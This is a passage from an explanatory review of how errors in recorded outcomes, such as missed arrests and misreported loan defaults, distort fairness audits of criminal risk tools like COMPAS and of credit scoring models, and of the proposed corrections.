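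The estimates depend heavily on the assumption behind them. A second method, which assumes that reoffending is perfectly predictable, gave 55% and 44% from the same model. Those numbers can't be right if police miss the same share of reoffenders at every score. In ProPublica's file, 73% of white defendants in the high band had a new arrest, so police can have missed at most 27% of the reoffenders there. Fogliato and colleagues consider both methods' assumptions unlikely to hold.

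### Pennsylvania

Label error can also create a calibration problem that isn't real. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission found that a risk tool it had built appeared to overestimate risk for white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues didn't have that tool, so they built their own from the commission's records of people sentenced between 2004 and 2006. Their tool also appeared to overestimate risk for white offenders. In a test on 55,031 people, the chi-squared statistic was 164, compared with 9.36 for COMPAS.

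The fault could disappear if 1,001 white offenders were hidden reoffenders. Of the 31,607 white offenders in the data, 13,552 had a recorded new offence, so police would have missed 1,001 of 14,553 white reoffenders, or 6.9%. Since the analysis treats black offenders' records as complete, this is best read as a modest difference in the chance of getting caught. Similarly, in the regression test, calibration became possible once 3% of white offenders were hidden reoffenders, and above 13% the tool might *under*estimate white risk.

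The paper contradicts itself about the direction of the original miscalibration. Its section on the regression test says that the tool overestimated risk for white offenders, but its section on the chi-squared test says that the tool underestimated it. The first must be right, because adding hidden white reoffenders raises the white reoffending rate at a given score, which can correct the miscalibration only if the recorded white rate was too low for that score.

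The 1,001 is a minimum, and it again depends on the hidden reoffenders' scores. In the arrangement the computer found, 879 of them had scores in the top half of the scale. More would be needed if their scores fell elsewhere. Still, a gap of this size in the chance of arrest is plausible, and it matters for policy because lowering white offenders' scores to match their re-arrest rates would widen the racial gap in scores, perhaps to correct an error that existed only in the arrest data.

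### Simulated crimes in Harris County

Fogliato and colleagues' limits don't show which of the possible results is most likely. Zilka and colleagues tried to estimate the missing offences, using court records for 1992 to 2012 from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The records identify each person by a number, so the researchers could put together each person's criminal history.

They drew a sample of 10,000 people and calculated four scores for each: the PSA's scores for any new arrest and for a new violent arrest, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, and the British Offender Group Reconviction Scale. Then they matched black and white people of the same sex and age group who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. The average difference in scores was small, between 0.5% and 2.8% of each score's range.

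But this comparison uses arrests to measure what people did. People with equal numbers of arrests may have committed very different numbers of offences, as with the two men in differently policed neighbourhoods. To compare people who behaved alike, an auditor has to match them on the offences they committed.

Zilka and colleagues estimated the offences for each group $g$, defined by race, sex and age, and for each type of crime $c$. If $A_g^c$ is the number of arrests and $AR_g^c$ the arrest rate, the total number of crimes is

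$$N_g^c=\frac{A_g^c}{AR_g^c}.$$

The arrest rates for drug offences and drunk driving came from a national survey in which people report their own drug use and arrests. Those for violence, sexual offences and property crime came from the NCVS, the national survey of victims. People with no arrest record commit some of the crimes, so the researchers multiplied the total by a factor $\lambda_g^c$ before subtracting the arrests:

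$$U_g^c=\lambda_g^c N_g^c-A_g^c.$$

If two groups each have 1,000 drug arrests, and the arrest rate is 10% in the first and 5% in the second, the formula gives 10,000 crimes for the first and 20,000 for the second. With $\lambda=1$, there are 9,000 and 19,000 unrecorded crimes to distribute.

The researchers then assigned these crimes to individuals at random, making people who already had arrests of that type more likely to receive them. Each person's weight was the group's average number of unrecorded crimes plus $\omega$ times that person's own arrests. If the average is five and $\omega=1$, someone with five arrests receives twice as many unrecorded crimes as someone with none. If $\omega=10$, they receive eleven times as many. Finally, they matched people again, this time on arrests and simulated crimes together.

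| Score | Black–white gap, matched on arrests | Black–white gap, matched on estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new arrest | 1.1 points | 7.1 points |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9 points | 4.7 points |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Virginia pretrial tool | 2.8 points | 10.7 points |

The paper's abstract gives the second range as 4.5 to 11.0 points, though the highest figure in its results is slightly below 11.0. These are percentage points of each score's range, not of the chance of a new crime. The PSA's new-arrest score runs from 1 to 6, so 7.1 points is about a third of one level. That is equivalent to one black person in three scoring a level higher than a white person with the same estimated history. The difference could change a decision for someone near a cutoff, but most people would have the same score either way.

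The increase was larger for men than for women, and for women it was sometimes too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people barely changed. That result is unreliable because the victim survey data included too few Hispanic people to estimate their arrest rates, so Zilka and colleagues used the rates for white people.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

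The surveys and the formula determine the direction of the main result before the simulation is run. If the surveys give black people a higher arrest rate per crime, the formula assigns more unrecorded crimes to white people with the same number of arrests. When a black person and a white person are then matched on crimes, a score that counts arrests will be higher for the black person. The simulation adds an estimate of the size of this difference, which depends on the inputs.

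The arrest rates are the least secure input. They are national averages, and police in one county may treat drug offences very differently from police elsewhere. To see what a larger local disparity would do, Zilka and colleagues doubled, tripled and quintupled the arrest rates for black people. Multiplying by five widened the gap for the PSA's new-arrest score from 7.1 to 14.2 points. They didn't try a smaller disparity because they reasoned that it would not increase the harm. This is a significant omission for the violent score, since police files suggest that the disparity there may be reversed.

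The drug survey also doesn't quite fit the formula, because it gives the share of drug users who were arrested, while the formula needs the share of drug offences that led to an arrest. Someone who used cannabis once and someone who used heroin every day each count as one user.

There is a similar problem with $\lambda$. The results in the table use $\lambda=1$, which assumes that people in the arrest records committed all of their group's crimes. This is plainly untrue of drug use. The researchers also tried values down to 0.3 and values estimated from data, and the gaps between black and white people changed only moderately. But the estimated values don't quite fit the formula. Suppose 100 people in a group have an arrest record, 40 of them used drugs last year, and the group has 1,000 users. In the formula, $\lambda$ is the share of users who have a record, which is 4%, but the estimation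 method gives the share of people with a record who used drugs, which is 40%.

No public data exist on how unrecorded crimes are distributed among individuals, so $\omega$ is a guess. But values from 1 to 10 made less difference to the black–white gap than the choice of tool did. The paper's margins of error, mostly under half a point for the main results, understate the uncertainty because they cover only the variation between five runs of the simulation with different random numbers, and leave out any error in the arrest rates.

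The largest gap is also the least trustworthy, because Harris County's records lack three of the Virginia tool's items: outstanding warrants, time at the current address, and employment or childcare. For a fourth item, history of drug abuse, the researchers used past drug convictions, so their version of the score depends more on drug enforcement than the real one does.

### Possible and likely results

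Zilka and colleagues' study doesn't replicate Fogliato and colleagues' findings, because the two studies examine different parts of a risk tool. Fogliato and colleagues took the COMPAS scores as given and examined how the audit results change if the recorded later outcomes are wrong. Zilka and colleagues used Harris County data to check whether people with similar pasts get similar scores. Because their analysis uses no later outcomes, it can't give a corrected false positive rate or show that a tool overestimates black people's future offending, although it makes such overestimation more plausible for tools that rely on drug arrests.

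The limits for COMPAS hold for any arrangement of hidden reoffenders once $\alpha$ is fixed, but they are often too wide to be useful. The Harris County analysis gives precise figures, but their accuracy depends on the surveys and the rules for assigning crimes.

Better data on individuals could bring the two approaches together. If a self-report study of Broward defendants showed that police miss no more than 10% of white reoffenders, at most 107 of the white defendants in ProPublica's file would be hidden reoffenders. The true false positive rate for white defendants would then be between 18% and 25%. With 295 hidden reoffenders, it could be between 5% and 29%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest using self-report studies and research on wrongful arrests in this way.

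Neil and Zanger-Tishler found in 2024 that few researchers had tried to measure how much bias faulty arrest records add to risk tools. Newer audits have improved other parts of the method. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) offers a test of whether a gap between groups is due to chance, using recorded outcomes from a National Institute of Justice dataset. More data reduce the role of chance but don't reduce label error, so if police miss twice as many reoffenders in one group, a larger sample only makes the misleading gap more statistically significant.

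*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) re-examined COMPAS and compared how soon people were re-arrested, not just whether they were re-arrested within two years. Among people rated low risk, black defendants were re-arrested sooner and more often than white defendants. The difference remained among people with the same score on the 1 to 10 scale. There was no significant difference in the medium and high bands. On its face, this means COMPAS underestimates the risk of low-rated black defendants.

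But the timing of arrests also depends on policing. Suppose two people each commit one offence a month, and police make an arrest for 10% of one person's offences and 5% of the other's. The first would wait an average of 10 months for an arrest and the second 20, although they offend equally often. The 2025 analysis checked whether errors in the risk scores could explain the gap, but that check doesn't show whether arrests are a fair record of offending.

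Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel's view that it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to estimate the risk of true offending directly. For COMPAS, error rates still differ by race under a wide range of assumptions about unrecorded reoffending, but it is unknown whether the same COMPAS score means the same risk of a new crime for black and white defendants.

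## What is known about label error in audits of credit models?

Much less is known about label error in audits of credit models than in audits of criminal risk tools. Nobody appears to have estimated how many defaults credit files miss or wrongly record in each racial group and then recalculated a model's fairness. Most studies measure noise in the information that predicts default and treat the recorded default as correct. The best evidence on the label itself is a side calculation in one of these studies, in which a proxy for mortgage default produced false entries about twice as often for minority borrowers as for others.

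### Noisier scores for some borrowers

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) asked whether credit scores predict default less well for disadvantaged groups. They linked TransUnion files on 50 million US consumers, covering 2009 to 2017, to property records and a marketing database of names and addresses. They estimated each person's race from their name and the racial make-up of their census block, and put all minorities into one category. For income, they used TransUnion's estimate, which comes from a model trained on tax data, and counted the bottom quarter as low income.

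These group assignments contain errors too. For home purchase loans where borrowers had reported their own race, the estimate matched the reported race about 90% of the time. But fewer than half of the borrowers classed as minority by either the estimate or their own report were classed as minority by both. Random errors like these usually make a gap between groups look smaller than it is.

Among mortgage applicants, VantageScore had an AUC of 0.805 for minority applicants and 0.863 for others. The gap by income was larger, at 0.787 against 0.868.

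One possible cause of the racial gap is that developers fit a single model to everyone, so the majority dominates it. Blattner and Nelson tested this by building their own models with data on about 365,000 applicants. They trained a separate model for each group, then tried giving both groups equal weight in one model. The gap in their most accurate type of model stayed between 0.046 and 0.048 in every version.

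The contents of the files mattered more. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were more likely to have few accounts. They were also more likely to have a serious past delinquency, which makes future default harder to predict. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types by how thick their file was, whether it included a mortgage, and whether they had defaulted before. Differences in the mix of types accounted for 46% of the gap by race and 53% of the gap by income. Most of the remainder was among people with no past default, and Blattner and Nelson tentatively attribute it to less stable incomes.

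They then estimated how much the noise harms borrowers, using a model of a lender who sees a credit score and some other information. To find out how risky borderline applicants are, they used the fact that banks lend more freely just before regulators examine their lending in poorer areas. For example, if a bank makes ten extra loans and has three extra defaults, the borderline applicants' default rate is 30%.

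In the model, the estimated standard deviation of the noise in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. If their scores were as precise as those of other applicants, the approval rate for minority applicants would rise from 37.4% to 45.4%, and the gap with other applicants would fall from 17.1 percentage points to 9.1. The approval gap for low-income applicants would fall only from 17.8 points to 17.0, although the paper's abstract describes a reduction of about half for disadvantaged groups.

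### Noise in the score or noise in the label?

Errors in recorded defaults also lower the AUC, so some of this apparent noise could be in the label. Suppose the score's true AUC was 0.863 for both groups and the labels for non-minority applicants were perfect. The measured AUC for minority applicants would fall to 0.805 if about 16% of those without a recorded default had really defaulted, by the formula given earlier for missed events. False entries would have the same effect if they made up about 16% of minority applicants' recorded defaults.

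False entries are unlikely to explain the whole gap. For them to do so, 16% of recorded defaults would have to be false. Since about a quarter of all the applicants had a recorded 90-day delinquency, at least one in 20 non-defaulters would then have a false entry, which is as high as the Federal Trade Commission's figure for harmful errors of every kind. A smaller excess could still contribute. If 3% of minority applicants' recorded defaults were false, that would account for about a fifth of the gap. Missed defaults are harder to rule out because nobody knows how common they are.

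Blattner and Nelson also found that default falls less steeply with rising scores for minority applicants, which they interpret as a sign of noisier scores. Falsely recorded defaults would produce the same pattern. Suppose 10% of people with a low score and 1% of people with a high score actually default, a ratio of ten to one. If the files miss a fifth of the defaults at both scores, the recorded rates are 8% and 0.8%, and the ratio is unchanged. If the files instead record false defaults for 1% of non-defaulters, the rates are 10.9% and 2.0%, and the ratio drops to about 5.5 to one. The lender model uses this slope to estimate noise, so its estimate could also include the effect of false defaults.

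They do name uneven reporting of defaults as a possible source of error, for example when one group borrows more from lenders that don't report. To look for missing information, they added payday loan records from a specialist bureau to their models, and the racial gap stayed at 0.047. But they used those records only as predictors. A person who defaulted only on a payday loan still counted as a good payer, so the test provides little evidence about missed defaults.

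The same uncertainty affects audits that use other measures. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) compares the share of defaults that models correctly predict in each income group. This measure is one minus the false negative rate, so false default entries can distort it badly.

### Guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid

*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) notes that developers often train credit models only on accepted applicants. Blattner and Nelson included rejected applicants by using a substitute label. They counted a mortgage applicant as a defaulter if that person fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home equity line within 24 months, whether or not the lender had approved the mortgage. More than 90% of applicants had at least one loan of some kind that could be observed.

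The substitute can be checked on approved applicants, whose mortgage records exist. It caught 35% of those who fell behind on their mortgage, and 42% of the people it flagged had really done so. The paper's counts for each group allow the two error rates to be calculated, with the mortgage record as the true outcome:

| Approved applicants | Behind on mortgage | Missed by the substitute | Falsely flagged, among those not behind |
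|---|---|---|---|
| Non-minority | 5.1% | 65% | 2.7% |
| Minority | 10.3% | 62% | 5.5% |
| Higher income | 4.7% | 69% | 2.4% |
| Low income | 11.3% | 54% | 6.3% |

This is differential label error, measured in a real credit dataset. An auditor who compared only default rates by race would not notice it, because the substitute gives rates of 4.3% and 8.8%, almost the same ratio as in the mortgage records. The miss rates are probably too high, because the share of borrowers behind on their mortgage is close to the study's figure for payments 30 days late and far above its figure for 90 days. Some of the "missed" defaulters may therefore have been late only briefly.

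The substitute is a reasonable label for financial trouble in general, but a poor one for failure to repay a mortgage.

Blattner and Nelson therefore tried another method, which estimates mortgage outcomes for rejected applicants from the link between mortgage default and other defaults among approved ones. For approved minority applicants with scores above 620, 93% of those with no other default kept up their mortgage, and so did 72% of those with one. Among the corresponding rejected applicants, 32% had defaulted on another loan. If the same link held for them, the share who would have kept up a mortgage is

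$$0.68 \times 0.93 + 0.32 \times 0.72 = 0.86.$$

For non-minority applicants, the figure is 93%. With outcomes estimated this way, the score's AUC was 0.70 for minority applicants and 0.75 for others, so the racial gap was nearly as large as before. The income gap shrank from 0.08 to 0.03. The choice of label therefore affects the measured income gap much more than the racial gap.

The method still assumes that approved and rejected people with the same record on other loans would be equally likely to repay a mortgage. A lender may have rejected someone who could easily afford a car payment because the mortgage was too large for their income. If this happened more often in one group, the estimated outcomes would be too favorable for that group. The researchers also inferred a rejection whenever no new mortgage appeared within three quarters, so some people counted as rejected may have withdrawn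 their application.

### Does the definition of default matter?

Blattner and Nelson found that the racial gap in the credit score's accuracy, measured by AUC, changed little with the number of days late that counted as delinquency. The gap was 0.053 at 60 days and 0.058 at both 90 and 120 days.

The definition of delinquency made more difference to the default rates. For approved refinancing loans in the poorer areas studied, the average rate of any delinquency was 5.5% for minority borrowers and 4.2% for others. Counting only delinquencies of at least 90 days, it was 1.4% for both groups. These are regression estimates with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, so there could still be a small difference in the 90-day rates. Still, an auditor could find unequal base rates under one definition and equal ones under the other, which determines whether a tool can satisfy both sides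 of the COMPAS dispute at once.

Some audits use a different label in place of default. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses African data in which the label is whether someone has a bank account, because the available default datasets lacked the group information that the audit needed. The paper warns that the size of its fairness gaps may not carry over to default. A person in a remote village may have no account because there is no bank nearby, which doesn't show whether they would repay a loan.

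Using data from a different credit bureau would be another useful check, since some lenders report to only one. Blattner and Nelson used only TransUnion's data, and the other large US study of score accuracy used only Experian's.

### A better model, judged by the same records

In that study, *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) followed a million households in Experian's files from 2004 to 2015 and compared a widely used credit score with their own machine-learning model. Both predicted the usual 90-day label, excluding debts in collection. The files contained no data on race, so the "minority" group in the full sample consists of people in ZIP codes where more than half the population is black or Hispanic.

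| Group | AUC, credit score | AUC, new model |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom fifth by income | 0.735 | 0.855 |
| Higher incomes | 0.867 | 0.908 |
| Under 30 | 0.824 | 0.881 |
| 30 and over | 0.865 | 0.913 |
| Minority | 0.802 | 0.881 |
| Non-minority | 0.864 | 0.910 |

The existing score did worst for low-income people, 93% of whom had a thin file. Albanesi and Vamossy define this as less than ten years of credit history or fewer than three types of loan. The new model improved accuracy for everyone, but most for the disadvantaged groups. It cut the racial gap from 0.062 to 0.029 and the income gap from 0.132 to 0.053.

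Albanesi and Vamossy conclude that a better algorithm can overcome poor data, contrary to Blattner and Nelson. The results conflict less than this suggests, because in Blattner and Nelson's study a machine-learning model also beat VantageScore for every group and slightly narrowed the gaps. There may have been less room for improvement in that study because its sample was mortgage applicants, who tend to have fuller credit files than the general population.

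Lenders could easily have recorded the 90-day outcome unevenly. The outcome also comes from one bureau and leaves out unreported debts, which some groups rely on more than others. The gap in student loan reporting does not affect the data, which end well before it.

The same entry can also be both a predictor and the outcome. In a typical quarter, 7.8% of people already had an account at least 90 days past due. If that account is still listed as late in the following quarter, the person counts as a defaulter, even if the entry is out of date or belongs to someone else. A model can gain accuracy by learning which old entries tend to stay in the files. This would help most in groups with many past delinquencies, the same groups for which the new model improved most.

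Albanesi and Vamossy give some evidence against this explanation. Their model worked about as well for people who were up to date on every account as for people who were behind on at least one, so carried-over entries can't be the only source of its accuracy. A stricter check would count only accounts that first became 90 days late after the date of the score.

### A score that only looks calibrated

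Missed defaults can hide miscalibration in the same way as missed arrests. In a hypothetical example, two groups have the same recorded default rate of 10% at a certain credit score. The first group's lenders report every default, but the second group's lenders report only 80%, so the true rates are 10% and 12.5%. An auditor using these records would conclude that the score is calibrated, and a lender who relied on the score would underestimate losses in the second group by a fifth.

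*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows the same effect in a simulation. As errors in one group's recorded outcomes increase, the model stays calibrated to the records but becomes less calibrated to the true outcomes.

Real credit scores often aren't calibrated even to recorded outcomes. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) linked credit files to government data in *Credit Access in the United States*, so they didn't have to guess race from names or neighbourhoods. Their preliminary draft, *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States*, covers more than 20 million people, and its figures may have changed since. Among borrowers with a score of 650, about 61% of those who were black and 47% of those who were white became delinquent within four years. By this test, the score understates black borrowers' risk relative to white borrowers'.

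That result seems much less sensitive to label error than the calibration tests of COMPAS, where errors in the records of 20 or 30 people could change the answer. If the files recorded every black defaulter, they would have to miss 23% of the white ones for the true rates to be equal. If false entries were the cause, more than a quarter of the black borrowers who never defaulted would need a false entry, which is not believable. And if black borrowers use unreported loans more, as the figures on buy-now-pay-later suggest, the true gap is probably wider than the recorded one.

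The draft's other main finding is more vulnerable to label error. Among people with no later delinquency on record, black borrowers scored about 40 points lower than white borrowers, so the same score can look biased in opposite directions under the two tests. But this group includes any defaulters whom the files missed. If missed defaulters made up a tenth of the black borrowers in the group and scored 100 points below the other black borrowers, and none of the white borrowers were missed defaulters, the gap among real non-defaulters would be 30 points.

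### Scrambling labels on purpose

Another approach is to corrupt labels that are assumed to be correct. Maurino (2025) did this in *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment*, using an open dataset of 32,581 loans, 22% of them in default. He swapped 30% or 50% of the training labels, trained standard models on the altered data and tested the models on clean data. The paper names ten models and reports results for nine, including logistic regression, random forests and a small neural network.

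He measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of defaults a model catches with the share of its default predictions that are right, and runs from 0 to 1. All nine models did worse with 30% of the labels swapped:

| Model | Clean labels | 30% swapped | 50% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.826 | 0.624 | 0.236 |
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.558 | 0.001 |
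| Random forest | 0.660 | 0.551 | 0.212 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.585 | 0.469 | 0.294 |

The error levels are far beyond anything likely in a credit file. Swapping half of all labels at random gives defaulters and good payers the same 50% chance of a recorded default, so no model could learn from the labels. Even at 30%, most of the recorded defaults are false. Out of 10,000 loans with 2,200 real defaults, 1,540 of the defaults keep the right label, and 2,340 good loans are wrongly recorded as defaults.

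Random swapping also can't show how differential label error affects an audit, because it changes labels at the same rate in every group. Maurino leaves fairness to future work. *GFLC* (2025), a paper on correcting labels, comes closer to testing differential error. It adds errors that depend on both a person's group and their label, at rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, but its method isn't specific to credit.

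The missing experiment would be easy to run. Maurino's software lets the user choose which rows to corrupt, and the loan data include each borrower's age. A researcher could delete a fifth of the defaults among borrowers under 30, leave the other labels unchanged, and compare audits using the altered and original labels.

### What the law requires

US law gives outside auditors little help. Companies that sell credit scores must disclose the four most important factors behind them, but Albanesi and Vamossy point out that they don't have to publish how well the scores predict default. Congress ordered a one-off study of how well they do in 2003, which the Federal Reserve published in 2007. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also bars developers from using race in a credit model, so a lender may not know its borrowers' race and may have to estimate it for an audit. The duty to report accurately,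 described earlier, covers only the accounts that a lender chooses to report.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10 calls for their training and test data to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It sets no standard for how closely default labels must match what borrowers did. A lender's labels could agree exactly with the credit bureau's files and still omit all the defaults on loans that nobody reported to the bureau.

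## Can the label be replaced or corrected?

Researchers can correct label error if they know how often it occurs in each group, but the recorded outcomes don't contain that information. A correction based on a bad estimate can be as far from the truth as the uncorrected data. Replacing re-arrest with convictions or arrests for violent crimes introduces other errors. Fogliato and colleagues calculated limits on how wrong an audit of COMPAS might be, but these limits don't correct the audit. The remaining options are to change the model's inputs, compare several labels, adjust the data with estimated error rates, or force the model to treat groups alike.

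### Leaving out an input

An extra input will generally improve a model's predictions of arrest, but it can worsen predictions of offending. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that this can happen when the label differs systematically from the true outcome. Developers often give a model every input they have, expecting it to ignore the useless ones, so they may include inputs that make predictions of offending worse.

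Let $X$ be the inputs a model already uses and $Z$ a further one. Write $S_X$ for the model's estimate of the chance of re-arrest from $X$ alone, and $S_{XZ}$ for its estimate from both. The paper's main result is equivalent to

$$E[(S_{XZ}-Y^*)^2]-E[(S_X-Y^*)^2]=E[\mathrm{Var}(S_{XZ}\mid X)]-2\,E[\mathrm{Cov}(S_{XZ},Y^*\mid X)].$$

The left side is the change in squared error on the true outcome when the developer adds $Z$. On the right, the variance term measures how much $Z$ spreads out the predictions for people with the same $X$, and it is never negative. The covariance term is positive if $Z$ moves predictions in the same direction as the true outcome. If $Z$ moves them in the opposite direction, the right side is positive and the model gets worse.

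A model should omit a single input that enters the prediction linearly if, among people with the same other inputs, that input's correlations with the label and with the true outcome have opposite signs.

In a hypothetical example, equal numbers of people come from two neighbourhoods, and all have the same past arrests. In the heavily policed neighbourhood, 50% reoffend and police catch 80% of them, so the re-arrest rate is 40%. In the other, 60% reoffend and police catch half of them, so the rate is 30%. A model trained on re-arrest that ignores neighbourhood predicts 35% for everyone, which is 15 points below the reoffending rate in the first neighbourhood and 25 below it in the second. A model that uses neighbourhood is 10 and 30 points too low. Its average squared error is 500, compared with 425 for the simpler model, and it wrongly ranks the heavily policed neighbourhood as higher risk.

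An input can raise the squared error even when it predicts a difference in the right direction. If the true rates were 52% and 50%, using neighbourhood would improve the ranking but raise the squared error, because it would turn a 2-point difference into a 10-point one. With these re-arrest rates, the input reduces the squared error only if the true gap exceeds 5 points.

To apply the rule, a developer needs to know how the input relates to the true outcome, and arrest data can't show that. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony cases from a large US county, with real re-arrests, to compare a model using age and past arrests with one that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. They had no record of actual offending, so they simulated it under a range of assumptions, without establishing which one was true. The simpler model predicted offending better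 when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. The model that included the district did better when they assumed a strong enough link in the other direction.

Their health care example is better evidence, because it has a measure of the true outcome. They used a synthetic version of the data from Obermeyer's audit, in which medical cost is the label for medical need. They compared a model with 150 inputs, including past costs and demographics, to one with 128 inputs that left those out. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model enrolled more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more black patients.

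The same thing could happen in credit. A developer who trained a model on people scored in June 2022 might find that those with student debt had fewer recorded defaults, because missed student loan payments weren't reaching their credit files. These borrowers may have been missing more payments than others. Under the rule above, the developer should leave student debt out of the model.

It is less clear how much this remedy can achieve in criminal justice. Many risk tools already leave out location, so for them the result is mainly a reason not to add it. Most tools use past arrests, which contain the same kind of error as future ones. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that more information generally helps if the label differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the inputs.

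### Comparing several labels

An auditor with two or more labels for the same true outcome can check one against another. The comparison's usefulness depends on how each label comes about, which Mhasawade and colleagues represent with causal diagrams. In these diagrams, an arrow from offending to arrest means that offending causes arrest. If race and arrest are also linked by a path that bypasses offending, such as heavier policing, then arrest is a biased label.

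Some labels come before the true outcome instead of after it. If a lender cares about debts that borrowers never repay, a 90-day delinquency is an earlier step on the way there. It is a biased label if people in one group more often have relatives who help them catch up, since the same delinquency then leads to different losses. For a calibration test, the diagrams allow these conclusions:

| How the label arises | Score fails the test on the label | Score passes the test on the label |
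|---|---|---|
| After the true outcome, with no separate influence of group | It fails on the true outcome too | It probably passes, unless noise hides a gap |
| After the true outcome, with a separate influence of group | No conclusion | It probably fails on the true outcome |
| Before the true outcome, with no separate influence of group | It probably fails on the true outcome | It passes on the true outcome too |
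| Before the true outcome, with a separate influence of group | No conclusion | It probably fails on the true outcome |

Each "probably" depends on extra assumptions that Mhasawade and colleagues leave to future work.

Two labels can also contradict each other. If a yes-or-no label has the same error rates in both groups, its rate at a given score is $f+(1-m-f)$ times the true rate. As long as $m+f$ is below 1, the group with the higher true rate also has the higher recorded rate. So if one label suggests that a score overstates a group's risk and another suggests the opposite, at least one of them has differential label error. (Both have to stand for the same true outcome. Drug arrests and violent arrests could disagree because the groups really do differ in which offences they commit.)

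When two labels contradict each other, researchers need other evidence to tell which one is faulty. In the health data, at the same score, white patients had higher costs but fewer chronic conditions than black patients. Researchers blame the cost label only because they know that access to care is unequal.

Choosing the wrong one can do harm. When Mhasawade and colleagues added race to the cost model, costs became equal for black and white patients around the score at which doctors consider someone for the programme, but the gap in chronic conditions grew. An auditor with only the cost data would have recorded this as an improvement.

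The method needs at least one label that the auditor has good reason to think is unbiased, and Mhasawade and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could detect a biased label without one. For re-arrest, charges and convictions can't serve as that label, because they all begin with an arrest and carry over any bias in who gets arrested. Self-reported offending is a better candidate, if people in each group are equally honest about it. For loan default, an auditor could look for defaults in the records of lenders that don't report to the bureaus, but would have to persuade those lenders to share them.

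### Dividing by the share caught

Suppose police catch a share $c_a = 1-m_a$ of the reoffenders in group $a$, whatever their risk scores, and there are no false entries. The true reoffending rate is then the re-arrest rate divided by that share:

$$p^*_a = \frac{p_a}{c_a}.$$

Arrest rates from crime statistics can't be used for $c_a$, because they are calculated per offence, not per person. For example, the arrest rate for robbery is roughly 15% when unreported offences are included, so dividing a 30% re-arrest rate by it would give an impossible reoffending rate of 200%.

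Recall group B from the worked example of an even-handed tool. Of its 1,000 members, 500 reoffend and police catch half of them. The tool flags 175 of the 250 people with a new arrest and 325 of the 750 without one. Here is the corrected audit for different estimates of $c$:

| Estimated share of reoffenders caught | Reoffending rate | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no correction) | 25% | 43% | 35% |
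| 60% | 42% | 36% | 58% |
| 50% (the true share) | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 40% | 63% | 17% | 88% |

If the estimate is ten points too high, the correction removes only part of the error. If it is ten points too low, the corrected false positive rate is 13 points too low. The uncorrected rate was 13 points too high, so the correction doesn't make the error any smaller.

The estimate for group A, where police catch 80% of reoffenders, is less sensitive to errors in the assumed catch rate. A ten-point error moves group A's estimated reoffending rate from 50% to 44% or 57%, compared with 42% or 63% for group B. The correction is therefore less reliable for group B, which needs it more because police miss more of its reoffenders. Since the two groups' true reoffending rates are equal, a ten-point error in either group's catch rate also makes them appear to differ.

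Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small part of the population when collecting it for everyone is too expensive. If police catch about half of a group's reoffenders, a random sample of 100 known reoffenders would estimate that share with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and a sample of 400 would reduce the margin to about five. These margins assume that people tell the truth about their offences, which a larger sample cannot ensure.

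Guerdan and colleagues' method builds this kind of correction into training, and it did well in simulations when the error rates were known. Aditya Menon and others in 2015, and Jialu Wang and others in 2021, also showed how to learn from faulty labels under assumptions about the errors. In 2020 Heinrich Jiang and Ofir Nachum proposed using a fairness constraint to choose the weights on training examples. The developer then doesn't have to guess the error rates, but does have to assume that the true outcomes would satisfy the constraint.

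Another proposal, from Maria De-Arteaga and others, is to learn from experts' past decisions in cases where the experts were confident and consistent. This would help where experienced staff know something the label misses, but judges who all shared a prejudice would also be consistent.

### Which constraints survive bad labels?

A fairness constraint is a requirement that a developer imposes on a model during or after training, such as flagging the same share of each group. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) asked which constraints a model still satisfies on the true outcomes when its training labels are wrong. They analysed a firm that sets a separate cutoff for each group and accepts everyone above it, and they allowed errors in only one group's labels at a time.

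In their paper a "positive" is a qualified person, such as someone who repays, so their true and false positive rates are not the ones in a recidivism audit. Translated into the terms used here, the results are:

| Error in the labels | Constraints that still hold | Constraint that generally fails |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events in the advantaged group | Equal share flagged, equal FNR | Equal FPR |
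| False entries in the disadvantaged group | Equal share flagged, equal FPR | Equal FNR |

As in the earlier formulas for audits, missed events that don't depend on the score distort the false positive rate but not the false negative rate, and false entries do the opposite. The equalised odds constraint requires both error rates to match across groups, so both kinds of error can affect it.

Label errors can make a lender's decisions worse even when it still satisfies a fairness constraint. If the disadvantaged group's records contain false defaults, a constrained lender raises its cutoff for both groups and turns away good customers in each. Its profits fall if the constraint requires the groups to have equal shares flagged or equal false positive rates.

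Liao and Naghizadeh tested the effect of label errors using repayment rates by FICO score. They treated the published rates as correct, then lowered them for black borrowers. Even at fairly low levels of error, a lender with no fairness constraint would have rejected every black applicant. All the fairness constraints they tried prevented that. Under the constraint that was vulnerable to these errors, the gap in false negative rates between groups rose from under 1 percentage point to about 4.

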